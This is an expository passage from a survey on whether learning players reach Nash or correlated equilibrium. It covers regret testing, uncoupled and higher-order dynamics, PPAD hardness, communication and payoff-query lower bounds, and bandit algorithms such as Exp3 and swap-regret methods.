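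Suppose both drivers in Chicken start by always yielding. Each gets about 6 in ordinary rounds and about 7 when experimenting with Dare, so with a tolerance of 0.5 both will probably draw new strategies. Suppose that, after some further draws, one always dares and the other always yields. The first gets about 7 in ordinary rounds and 6 when experimenting with Yield, while the second gets about 2 in ordinary rounds and almost nothing when experimenting with Dare. Both keep their strategies until a day of unrepresentative payoffs makes one of them switch, which happens less often when days are longer.

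Foster and Young prove that this works in every finite two-player game. For any $\varepsilon>0$, if the tolerance and the rate of experimentation are low enough, the grid is fine enough and the days are long enough, the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof is hard because one player's switch can cause the other's, and neither player knows when they have found an equilibrium. Foster and Young show that the players nevertheless take much less time to get near equilibrium than to leave it, but they do keep leaving, so their behaviour does not converge.

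*Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (Germano and Lugosi) extends the method to any number of players and obtains true convergence. Players occasionally draw a new strategy even when they are satisfied, so they cannot get permanently stuck. Over time, they lengthen the days, reduce the tolerance and make these extra draws less often, while limiting how far each new phase can undo the progress of the last. In almost all games, the mixed strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1, and a variant achieves this for players who see only their own payoffs. The players must still share a timetable and settings. The search is also slow, and the bound on the time needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium grows exponentially with the total number of actions.

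All of these rules are random searches with a stopping test. A player uses its payoffs to decide whether to keep its strategy, but it need not use them to choose which strategy to try next. Players must be free to try unpromising actions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that forbidding players to use their currently worst action rules out a general convergence result. In Jordan's game each player has only two actions, so this restriction forces everyone to play best replies, and play cycles.

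The search can also favour unattractive equilibria. The rule based on repeated blocks is more likely to find strongly mixed equilibria, because more sequences of actions match their frequencies. With blocks of three rounds in Chicken, nine pairs of sequences match the mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers sometimes crash, but only one pair matches each pure equilibrium.

### Exact and approximate equilibrium under bandit feedback

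Players who use regret testing never stop experimenting, so they never settle permanently on a pure equilibrium. This is unavoidable if they see only their own payoffs. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proves that no completely uncoupled dynamic makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure Nash equilibrium in almost all games that have one. But it also constructs a completely uncoupled dynamic that makes play converge with probability 1 to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

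The contrast depends on whether a player can keep experimenting. With two rounds of recall, a driver who sees the opponent dare and knows its own payoffs can confirm that Yield is a best reply without trying Dare, but a driver with bandit feedback has to try it. A single trial may mislead the driver, because the opponent may be experimenting in the same round. For example, two drivers who normally yield may both try Dare at once, earn 0 and wrongly conclude that yielding is best.

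More trials make such coincidences less likely but do not eliminate them. A player who permanently stops experimenting therefore risks stopping at a profile that is not an equilibrium, while one who never stops keeps leaving the pure equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium avoids this dilemma because a player can experiment with a small probability in every round and still lose less than $\varepsilon$. This explanation is heuristic, but it agrees with Hart and Mas-Colell's earlier remark that players who see only their own payoffs would probably have to experiment even at apparent equilibria.

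It also suggests why Babichenko's theorem does not contradict Germano and Lugosi's. Their players' mixed strategies converge, but the actions drawn from them can depart from a pure equilibrium infinitely often, as long as they do so ever more rarely. Reducing the rate of experimentation forever requires unbounded memory. In a 2010 discussion paper, Babichenko shows that with finite memory, no completely uncoupled dynamic can achieve even the weaker goal of making the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria approach 1 in almost all games that have them.

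### Where ordinary no-regret learning settles

Most learning algorithms do not search at random. In each round, those in the large follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) family, which includes multiplicative weights, choose the mixed strategy with the highest total payoff against past play, minus a penalty that stops the strategy from jumping abruptly to one action. These rules have low external regret, but they are attracted only to strict equilibria, in which each player's action is its unique best reply. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2020 and 2021 showing that, in almost all games, an equilibrium in which anyone mixes is not even locally stable under FTRL. Angeliki Giannou and colleagues, who contributed to that work, proved that an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play with high probability exactly when it is strict,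 and their analysis includes bandit feedback.

Chicken shows both cases. Replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, increases an action's probability in proportion to how much better it does than the player's current average. If the drivers dare with probabilities $x$ and $y$, Dare earns the first driver $1-3y$ more than Yield, so

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(1-3y),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(1-3x).$$

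At the mixed equilibrium, $x=y=1/3$. If one driver becomes slightly more likely to dare, the other becomes less likely to, which makes the first more likely still to dare. Close to this equilibrium, the difference $x-y$ grows like $e^{2t/3}$. Near (Dare, Yield), each driver's equilibrium action is clearly better, and the probabilities of the other actions shrink exponentially. In a game with no strict equilibrium, such as Jordan's or Shapley's, these rules have nothing to converge to.

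### Learning from trends

Mixed equilibria can become stable if players respond to trends in their payoffs as well as to current payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies "higher-order" dynamics, in which players keep track of other quantities besides their current strategies. In a simple anticipatory version, each player compares its payoffs with a running average of past ones, uses the difference to predict future payoffs, and responds to those predictions.

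Predicting payoffs can stabilise the equilibrium in Jordan's game. With every $a_i=1$, ordinary replicator dynamics has Jacobian eigenvalues $-1/2$ and $(1\pm i\sqrt3)/4$ at equilibrium, so some deviations spiral outwards. Predicting payoffs a time $\gamma$ ahead changes each eigenvalue $\mu$ to approximately $\mu/(1-\gamma\mu)$, if the running average adjusts quickly. With $\gamma=2$, the eigenvalues become $-1/4$ and $(-1\pm i\sqrt3)/4$, and all small deviations die out. When player 1 drifts from 1/2, its own payoffs do not change immediately, but player 3 reacts to the drift and player 2 reacts to player 3. The resulting trend in player 1's payoffs is the corrective signal that Hart and Mas-Colell's dynamics could not use.

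Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a finite game has an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some higher-order version of replicator dynamics converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. The same dynamic also works for games with nearly the same payoffs.

But no single rule of this kind works in every game. Some pairs of four-player games have the same payoff tables and the same fully mixed equilibrium, but in one game the players influence each other in a cycle, and in the other they form two separate pairs. All stable Jacobians of a given size have determinants of the same sign. The Jacobians for these two games have determinants of opposite signs, so no smooth higher-order rule of this kind can be exponentially stable at the equilibrium in both games. Each player can follow its rule without knowing the others' payoffs, but someone has to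 know enough about the game to choose the right rule.

A rule that reaches equilibrium may also behave strangely. With two players and two actions each, some mixed equilibria, including those of coordination games and Chicken, can be stabilised only if the added component is unstable on its own. In Toonsi and Shamma's example, a player using such a rule has one action that always gives a payoff of 1 and another that always gives 0, and ends up always choosing the one that gives 0.

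There is also a version for bandit feedback. The player estimates the payoff of the action it took by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of that action, and it sets its estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are correct on average. The player makes smaller and smaller adjustments, so the noise averages out, and it keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. Toonsi and Shamma show that for every game covered by the earlier result, some such algorithm converges to the mixed equilibrium with positive probability. This is weaker than Germano and Lugosi's guarantee, which holds with probability 1 and does not require a rule chosen for the particular game.

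### Limits that remain when payoffs are known

Deterministic dynamics can fail even if every player knows all the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues show this with a game introduced by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has many ties, and its Nash equilibria form a loop. The loop passes through the pure profiles (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), then returns to (1, 1). Between neighbouring profiles, one player mixes two actions while the other's action stays fixed.

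Suppose a continuous dynamic drew the whole space of strategies into this loop. After enough time, it would squeeze the space into a thin tube around the loop. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk continuously to a point within that space. The dynamic would carry every stage of this shrinking into the tube, so the loop could also be shrunk to a point inside the tube. This is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle. Some starting points must therefore never lead to equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues make the argument rigorous with the Conley index, a tool for comparing the shapes of sets to which a dynamic converges.

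The theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence. The Nash equilibria must be exactly the points to which play can return when arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way. This rules out a dynamic that leads to one equilibrium but drifts away from others. Under a weaker definition, every game has a trivial solution, a dynamic that moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium from everywhere. In games without such ties, a similar dynamic that slows to a stop at every equilibrium also meets the strict definition.

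The obstacle remains even when players only need to reach an approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues find a set of games with positive measure, so not just isolated exceptions, in which no dynamic converges in the strict sense to the set of $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria. Their method works for some values of $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover randomised rules such as regret testing.

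Players must compute an equilibrium before they can move straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask for dynamics that are locally tractable, meaning that players can compute each step in polynomial time. They conjecture that if such a dynamic converged to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD, which would make Nash equilibria computable in polynomial time. The implication is not immediate, because the dynamic could still need exponentially many steps.

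They prove versions of the conjecture for particular kinds of dynamic:

- If the dynamic always moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, a single step reveals a line that contains it. Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria on a given line, so P = PPAD would follow.
- A second family divides the space into regions with different target equilibria and blends the directions between them. A step from a random point then aims exactly at an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost never does otherwise. Computing such steps efficiently would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, that of deciding whether an equilibrium is unique, and would imply that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.
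- If the dynamic comes with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step until equilibrium, then PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

The general conjecture was open when it was published in February 2026, and the paper also shows why the method behind these proofs will probably not settle it. All three proofs treat the dynamic as a black box and use the steps it produces to find an equilibrium. But a dynamic can take tiny steps that anyone could compute from the payoffs, without ruling out that it converges later. If P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which polynomially many such steps are not enough to find even an approximate equilibrium.

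## How long would it take to reach Nash equilibrium?

Regret testing and its relatives eventually bring players close to a Nash equilibrium, but the known bounds on the time this takes are exponential. Three kinds of lower bound restrict how much faster any other rule could be. They differ in what the players know and in which resource is limited.

| Lower bound on | What the players know at the start | What they can do without limit | Unproved assumption |
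|---|---|---|---|
| Computing steps | Everyone's payoffs | Exchange information | P ≠ PPAD, or something stronger |
| Bits of communication | Their own payoffs | Compute | None |
| Payoff queries | No payoffs | Compute and exchange information | None |

Separate bandit learners with ordinary computers face all three limits at once.

### Computing an equilibrium from the full payoff table

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) explains why NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, does not fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. NP-complete problems are hard because a solution may not exist, but every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium must also have an extra property, such as the highest total payoff, existence is again in doubt and the problem becomes NP-complete.

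Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems whose solutions must exist for the same reason as in the problem End of the Line. The input is a pair of circuits, $S$ (successor) and $P$ (predecessor), that map $b$-bit strings to $b$-bit strings. An arrow goes from $x$ to a different string $y$ whenever $S(x)=y$ and $P(y)=x$. Each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and cycles. The all-zeros string starts a path, and the task is to find another string where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the path from the all-zeros string cannot go on forever or run back into itself. But there are $2^b$ strings, so with $b=100$ the path may have about $10^{30}$ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all circuits.

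A problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure can convert it into End of the Line, and it is PPAD-complete if another such procedure can convert End of the Line into it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and both directions of their proof use fixed points.

Nash's existence proof uses a continuous function on the space of strategies whose fixed points are the equilibria. If we suppose for simplicity that this space is a square, we can cut it into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. The function moves the corners of a three-coloured triangle in conflicting directions, so an approximate fixed point must be nearby. To find such a triangle, we enter the square through the one red-yellow edge on its boundary and keep crossing red-yellow edges.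 A triangle with only red and yellow corners has exactly two of these edges, so the walk enters by one and leaves by the other. It never branches, and it can stop only at a triangle whose third corner is blue. The triangles correspond to the strings, and the crossings to the arrows.

For the other direction, one first designs a function whose fixed points reveal the ends of the paths, then a game whose equilibria are those fixed points. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) describes a simple way to do the second step. Alice's mixed strategy represents a point $x$ and Bob's a point $y$. Alice's payoff is higher the closer $x$ is to $y$, and Bob's is higher the closer $y$ is to $f(x)$. The players are in equilibrium only when $x=y=f(x)$.

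The first PPAD-completeness proofs needed at least three players, and extending them to two was a surprise. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, also showed that if each player has $N$ actions, no algorithm finds even an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless P = PPAD. According to their earlier paper, *Computing Nash Equilibria*, the problem is already PPAD-complete at accuracy $1/N^\delta$ for any constant $\delta>0$.

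P ≠ PPAD is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since PPAD problems could be easy even if NP-complete ones are not. Some evidence supports it besides decades of failed attempts to solve PPAD problems quickly. An algorithm that can only run the two circuits, without looking inside them, needs exponentially many runs. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that standard kinds of cryptographic assumption also imply that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) constructs a PPAD problem that is hard on average for algorithms with access to a long random string, an idealised version of a cryptographic hash function.

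Learners may need a particular kind of equilibrium. In games without ties or similar coincidences, every equilibrium has an index of $+1$ or $-1$, and the indices add up to $+1$. In Chicken, the two pure equilibria have index $+1$ and the mixed one has $-1$. Under a broad class of dynamics, an isolated equilibrium must have index $+1$ to be asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting nearby stays near it and converges to it. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a positive-index equilibrium is as hard as the version of End of the Line that accepts only the finish of a path, not another start, as an answer. This version is at least as hard as the original, and nobody has shown that the two are equally hard.

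### Settling for a fixed accuracy

Players might be content to get within 0.01 of equilibrium, however many actions they have. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta used a sampling argument to show that this is easier.

Take a Nash equilibrium $(x,y)$ of a two-player game with $N$ actions each. Draw $k$ actions from $x$ and $k$ from $y$, and let $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ be the frequencies of the draws. For any action $j$ of the first player, $u_1(j,\hat y)$ is an average of $k$ independent draws with mean $u_1(j,y)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. The two players have $2N$ actions between them, so if

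$$k>\frac{2\ln(4N)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

there is a positive probability that no action's payoff is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Every action drawn from $x$ is a best reply to $y$, so against $\hat y$ it earns at most $\varepsilon/2$ less than the equilibrium payoff. No other action earns more than $\varepsilon/2$ above that payoff. The same holds for the second player, so $(\hat x,\hat y)$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

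An algorithm can therefore check every pair of lists of $k$ actions, which takes time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ this is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically in $N$. It is still far too slow in practice, because with 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each list has 1,659 entries.

If finding an equilibrium to a fixed accuracy were PPAD-complete, this algorithm would solve every PPAD problem in quasi-polynomial time, which seems unlikely. A matching lower bound therefore requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ PPAD. Rubinstein used the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD (ETH for PPAD), which holds that solving End of the Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(s)}$, where $s$ is the length of the two circuits' description. The tilde allows the exponent to fall short of $s$ by factors polynomial in $\log s$. Under this hypothesis,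 there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ for which finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

The proof turns an End of the Line problem of size $s$ into a game with $N=2^{s^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions per player. Since $\log N$ is about $\sqrt s$, a running time of $2^s$ is about $N^{\log N}$. Each action can encode only about $\sqrt s$ bits, so Bob's payoffs have to reward him for computing pieces of $f(x)$ from small pieces of $x$. Rubinstein also encodes the strings with an error-correcting code, which keeps successive strings on a path far apart, so that approximate play still identifies the right string.

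The theorem establishes only that some such constant exists. An accuracy of 1/2 is easy to reach. Let $i$ be any action for the first player, $j$ the second player's best reply to $i$, and $k$ the first player's best reply to $j$. If the second player plays $j$ and the first tosses a coin between $i$ and $k$, each plays a best reply half the time and can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best accuracy currently known to be achievable in polynomial time is about 0.3095 for two players and 1/2 for three. They also prove, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for every accuracy below the trivial value of 1, there is some fixed number of players at which the problem requires quasi-polynomial time.

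The dependence on $\varepsilon$ in the sampling algorithm is probably unavoidable too. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) proves a lower bound of $N^{(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{1-o(1)}}$ for accuracies that shrink slowly as $N$ grows. The proof assumes ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, "PCP for PPAD". The second conjecture is that large network games remain hard to solve even if a small fraction of the players may play badly. OpenAI proved it in September 2026.

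### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH for PPAD is modelled on the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $v$ true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of constraints on at most three variables each. The original hypothesis was that this takes time $2^{cv}$ for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

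$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}.$$

The two hypotheses are separate but related. A solution to End of the Line is easy to check, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT could also be used to find one. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because they save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the tilde in $2^{\tilde\Omega(s)}$ already allows for. Some papers, including *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, assume a stricter version without the tilde, which this argument does not cover.

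Rubinstein's bound needs a weaker assumption than this suggests. Suppose an algorithm found equilibria to the required accuracy in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ for some constant $\delta>0$. Combined with Rubinstein's construction, it would solve End of the Line in time $2^{s^{1-\delta/2+o(1)}}$, reducing the exponent by a factor polynomial in $s$. The new 3-SAT algorithms make no comparable improvement. Brunner and colleagues note that the exponent is still $v^{1-o(1)}$, and that it remains plausible that 3-SAT has no algorithm with exponent $v^{1-\delta}$ for any constant $\delta>0$. The quasi-polynomial bound for Nash equilibrium therefore still rests on an unrefuted conjecture.

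### Learning as a conversation

The bounds on communication need no conjecture. Suppose two players each know only their own payoff table and want to find an equilibrium by exchanging messages. One way is to act out an uncoupled learning process. In each round, both players work out their next action from their own payoffs and past play, and announce it. Naming one of $N$ actions takes $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ bits, so $T$ rounds take $2T\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ bits. If every conversation that finds an equilibrium must sometimes use at least $C$ bits, then

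$$T\ \ge\ \frac{C}{2\lceil\log_2 N\rceil}.$$

If the equilibrium lies in the players' current mixed strategies and not in the record of play, the players can end with a short message listing sampled actions, as in the argument of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. The same scheme works for bandit learners, because once both actions are public, each player can look up its payoff and feed only that number to its learning rule. The bound also covers players who use their early actions to encode their payoffs for each other.

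Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a two-player game, or learning that there is none, requires on the order of $N^2$ bits. For $n$ players with two actions each, Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved bounds on the order of $2^n$ for deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists and for finding an exact mixed one. But *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out a weakness in the result for mixed equilibria. The result relies on a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down, and players who want only an approximate equilibrium do not need those digits.

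*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) closed this gap. It proved that, for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, $n$ players with two actions each must exchange a number of bits exponential in $n$ to find an approximate equilibrium, even if they may randomise and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them need not be playing near-best responses. For two players, it proved a lower bound polynomial in $N$. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) improved this to $N^{2-o(1)}$. Since a payoff table has $N^2$ entries, players can do little better than communicate the whole table. By the inequality above, uncoupled learning then takes $N^{2-o(1)}$ rounds in the worst case. In a zero-sum game, no-regret learners with full information need only about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

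This bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below some small, unspecified value. Players can reach an accuracy of 0.382 by exchanging only polylogarithmically many bits. Göös and Rubinstein left open whether so few bits also suffice for approximate correlated equilibria of two-player games, and *Fast swap regret minimization* has since shown that they do, for any fixed accuracy.

### Learning by trying action profiles

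A payoff query names an action profile and returns every player's payoff there. Lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find an equilibrium also apply to bandit learners, because one program could run all $n$ of them. In each round it would collect their actions, query that profile once, and pass each learner its own payoff. If the learners always found an equilibrium within $T$ rounds, the program would find one with at most $T$ queries, so $T$ cannot be smaller than the number of queries the problem requires. Noise in the payoffs cannot lower this bound. The bound holds even if the learners agree on a joint plan and share everything they see.

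*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) shows that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game can take all $N^2$ queries, even if the game is zero-sum. The coin-toss method above finds a 1/2-approximate equilibrium with $2N-1$ queries, since it queries only one row and one column. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $N^2$ queries to do better than 1/2, even in constant-sum games.

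Randomising reduces the number of queries much more in zero-sum games than in general-sum games. In a zero-sum game, two no-regret learners can draw a profile from their current strategies and query its row and column, which gives both of them an unbiased estimate of every action's payoff. They need about as many rounds as with full information, which makes roughly $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ queries in all. In a general-sum game, two players who each know their own table can answer any query by telling each other one payoff. An algorithm with few queries would therefore let them find an equilibrium with little communication, so Göös and Rubinstein's lower bound on communication applies to queries too.

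With many players, the full payoff table is too large to read. Thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion action profiles. Babichenko's *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that even randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries in the number of players $n$ to find a well-supported $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses has an expected payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best available to that player. Rubinstein extended this to ordinary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria, with a bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$ for some constant $\varepsilon$. These bounds are for the worst case over all games, and known structure can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In some congestion games with $n$ drivers and $m$ roads, $mn$ queries are enough.

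The exponential bound does not apply to approximate correlated equilibria, even in games without special structure. In each round, every player can estimate what each of its actions would earn by varying its own action in a randomly drawn profile. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, this takes at most $nm$ queries per round, and a no-regret rule needs few enough rounds that the total number of queries is polynomial in $n$. Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan proved that randomisation and approximation are both necessary. A deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries even for an approximate correlated equilibrium, and so does a randomised algorithm that must find an exact one.

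## Which equilibria can players reach from their own payoffs alone?

A query algorithm finds approximate correlated equilibria with few queries because it can hold the other players' actions fixed while it tries each action of one player. A bandit learner cannot replay a round, so to keep its regret low, it has to use the single payoff it observes to estimate what each of its actions would have earned.

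### Exp3

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire solved this problem with Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". For one player with $m$ actions, let $\ell^t(k)=1-u^t(k)$ be the expected loss of action $k$ in round $t$. The player keeps an estimated total loss $\hat L(k)$ for each action, starting at zero. A common version of Exp3 repeats four steps.

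1. Choose each action $k$ with probability $x^t(k)$ proportional to $e^{-\eta\hat L(k)}$, where $\eta>0$ is a fixed learning rate.
2. Draw an action $a$ from these probabilities, play it and receive a payoff $v$.
3. Estimate the loss of $a$ as $\hat\ell^t(a)=(1-v)/x^t(a)$, and the loss of every other action as 0.
4. Add the estimates to the totals.

Dividing by the probability makes the estimates correct on average. The player draws $k$ with probability $x^t(k)$, and its estimate then averages $\ell^t(k)/x^t(k)$. Otherwise the estimate is 0. Its expected value is therefore

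$$x^t(k)\cdot\frac{\ell^t(k)}{x^t(k)}+\big(1-x^t(k)\big)\cdot 0=\ell^t(k).$$

Suppose a driver in Chicken dares with probability 0.1 against an opponent who always dares. Losses range from 0 to 1, and a crash is a loss of 1. On average, the driver yields in nine rounds out of ten and estimates the loss from Dare at 0. In the tenth, the driver crashes and estimates it at 1/0.1 = 10. The estimates average to 1, the true loss, but none of them is close to it.

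The estimates for an action get noisier as the player chooses it less often. The mean square of $\hat\ell^t(k)$ can be as large as $x^t(k)\cdot 1/x^t(k)^2=1/x^t(k)$. For example, a driver who dares once in a thousand rounds can get 999 estimates of 0 and one of 1,000 for daring. Exp3 provably learns from these estimates despite the noise.

Let $W^t$ be the sum of the weights $e^{-\eta\hat L(k)}$ after round $t$. Since $e^{-z}\le 1-z+z^2/2$ for $z\ge0$,

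$$\frac{W^t}{W^{t-1}}=\sum_j x^t(j)\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell^t(j)}\le 1-\eta\sum_j x^t(j)\hat\ell^t(j)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_j x^t(j)\hat\ell^t(j)^2 .$$

The sum starts at $m$ and never falls below the weight of any one action $k$. Taking logarithms, using $\ln(1+z)\le z$, and adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t,j} x^t(j)\hat\ell^t(j)-\sum_t\hat\ell^t(k)\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t,j} x^t(j)\hat\ell^t(j)^2 .$$

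On average, the left-hand side is how much more the player lost than it would have by always playing $k$. In the last sum, a rare action has a large mean square, but the formula multiplies it by the small probability of playing that action. The two cancel, so each action adds at most 1 per round. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln m/(mT)}$, the whole bound comes to

$$\sqrt{2mT\ln m}.$$

The average per round falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T\ge 2m\ln m/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 4,600 rounds for ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

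This version explores without a separate rule for doing so. An action the player isn't playing accumulates no estimated losses while the others do, so its probability recovers. The original algorithm estimated gains instead and had to mix in some uniformly random play.

### Opponents who react

The bound above compares expected payoffs, which is enough if all the payoffs are fixed in advance (an oblivious adversary). Other learners are not oblivious, because the player's random draws affect their payoffs and therefore their later strategies.

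Suppose a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's side, Left or Right, and 0 otherwise. The player chooses its side by tossing a coin in every round. The opponent waits to see the first toss and plays that side forever after. The player's expected payoff is about $T/2$. Playing a fixed side against the same opponent moves would also earn about $T/2$ in expectation, because the opponent is equally likely to settle on either side. Averaged over both possible histories, the record therefore satisfies this player's condition for a CCE. But the players experience only one history, and in either one the condition fails, because always playing the side the opponent settled on would have earned almost $T$.

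So the player needs a high-probability bound on the realised regret, which is the regret in the history that actually occurs. Exp3's estimates are too erratic for this, since one bad draw of a rare action can keep the player away from it for a long time. The variant Exp3-IX ("implicit exploration") divides the observed loss by $x^t(a)+\gamma$ instead of $x^t(a)$. This slightly underestimates losses but caps every estimate at $1/\gamma$. Gergely Neu proved in 2015 that, with suitable settings, the realised regret of Exp3-IX is at most of order $\sqrt{mT\log(m/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$.

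Players can therefore reach a CCE from bandit feedback. If $n$ players with up to $m$ actions each use such a rule, then after about $m\log(mn/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds the joint frequencies of play are an $\varepsilon$-CCE with probability at least $1-\delta$. This number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of players, whereas the size of the payoff table and the worst-case number of rounds needed for an approximate Nash equilibrium both grow exponentially.

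### Correlated equilibrium from one's own payoffs

To reach a CE, a player must also ask of each action $j$ whether it should have played some $k$ in the rounds when it chose $j$. Hart and Mas-Colell's reinforcement procedure of 2001 answers this with reweighted payoffs. If $a^\tau$ and $v^\tau$ are the player's action and payoff in round $\tau$, it computes

$$C^t(j,k)=\frac1t\Big(\sum_{\tau\le t:\,a^\tau=k}\frac{x^\tau(j)}{x^\tau(k)}\,v^\tau-\sum_{\tau\le t:\,a^\tau=j}v^\tau\Big).$$

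The second sum is what the player earned from $j$. The first estimates what the player would have earned by choosing $k$ instead, using only rounds in which the player did choose $k$. The ratio of probabilities corrects for how often the player chooses each action, much as dividing by the action's probability does in Exp3.

A player who has just played $j$ switches to each other action $k$ with probability proportional to the positive part of $C^t(j,k)$, and plays $j$ again with the remaining probability. The player also tries a random action with a small probability. If this small probability stays constant, play approaches the set of approximate CE, and if it falls slowly enough, play approaches the set of exact CE. The arithmetic is simple, but the theorem covers only the limit and assumes that every player uses the procedure.

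Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a method that bounds a player's swap regret after any number of rounds, whatever the others do. The player runs $m$ copies of a no-regret algorithm, one for each action. In every round, copy $j$ proposes a mixed strategy $q_j$, and the player looks for a strategy $x$ that satisfies

$$x(k)=\sum_j x(j)\,q_j(k)\qquad\text{for every action }k.$$

The distribution $x$ is stationary, which means that choosing a copy with probabilities $x$ and then drawing an action from that copy's distribution gives the same action probabilities as drawing from $x$ directly. In Chicken, suppose the copy for Dare assigns probability 0.8 to daring and the copy for Yield assigns it probability 0.1. Then $x(\text{Dare})=0.8\,x(\text{Dare})+0.1\,(1-x(\text{Dare}))$, so the driver dares with probability 1/3.

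The player then charges copy $j$ with a share $x(j)$ of the round's losses. Each copy does nearly as well on its share as any single replacement $\phi(j)$ would have:

$$\sum_t x^t(j)\Big(\sum_k q_j^t(k)\,\ell^t(k)-\ell^t(\phi(j))\Big)\le R_j .$$

When we add these inequalities over all $j$, the first terms sum to the player's actual loss, $\sum_k x^t(k)\ell^t(k)$, by stationarity. The swap regret is therefore at most $\sum_j R_j$.

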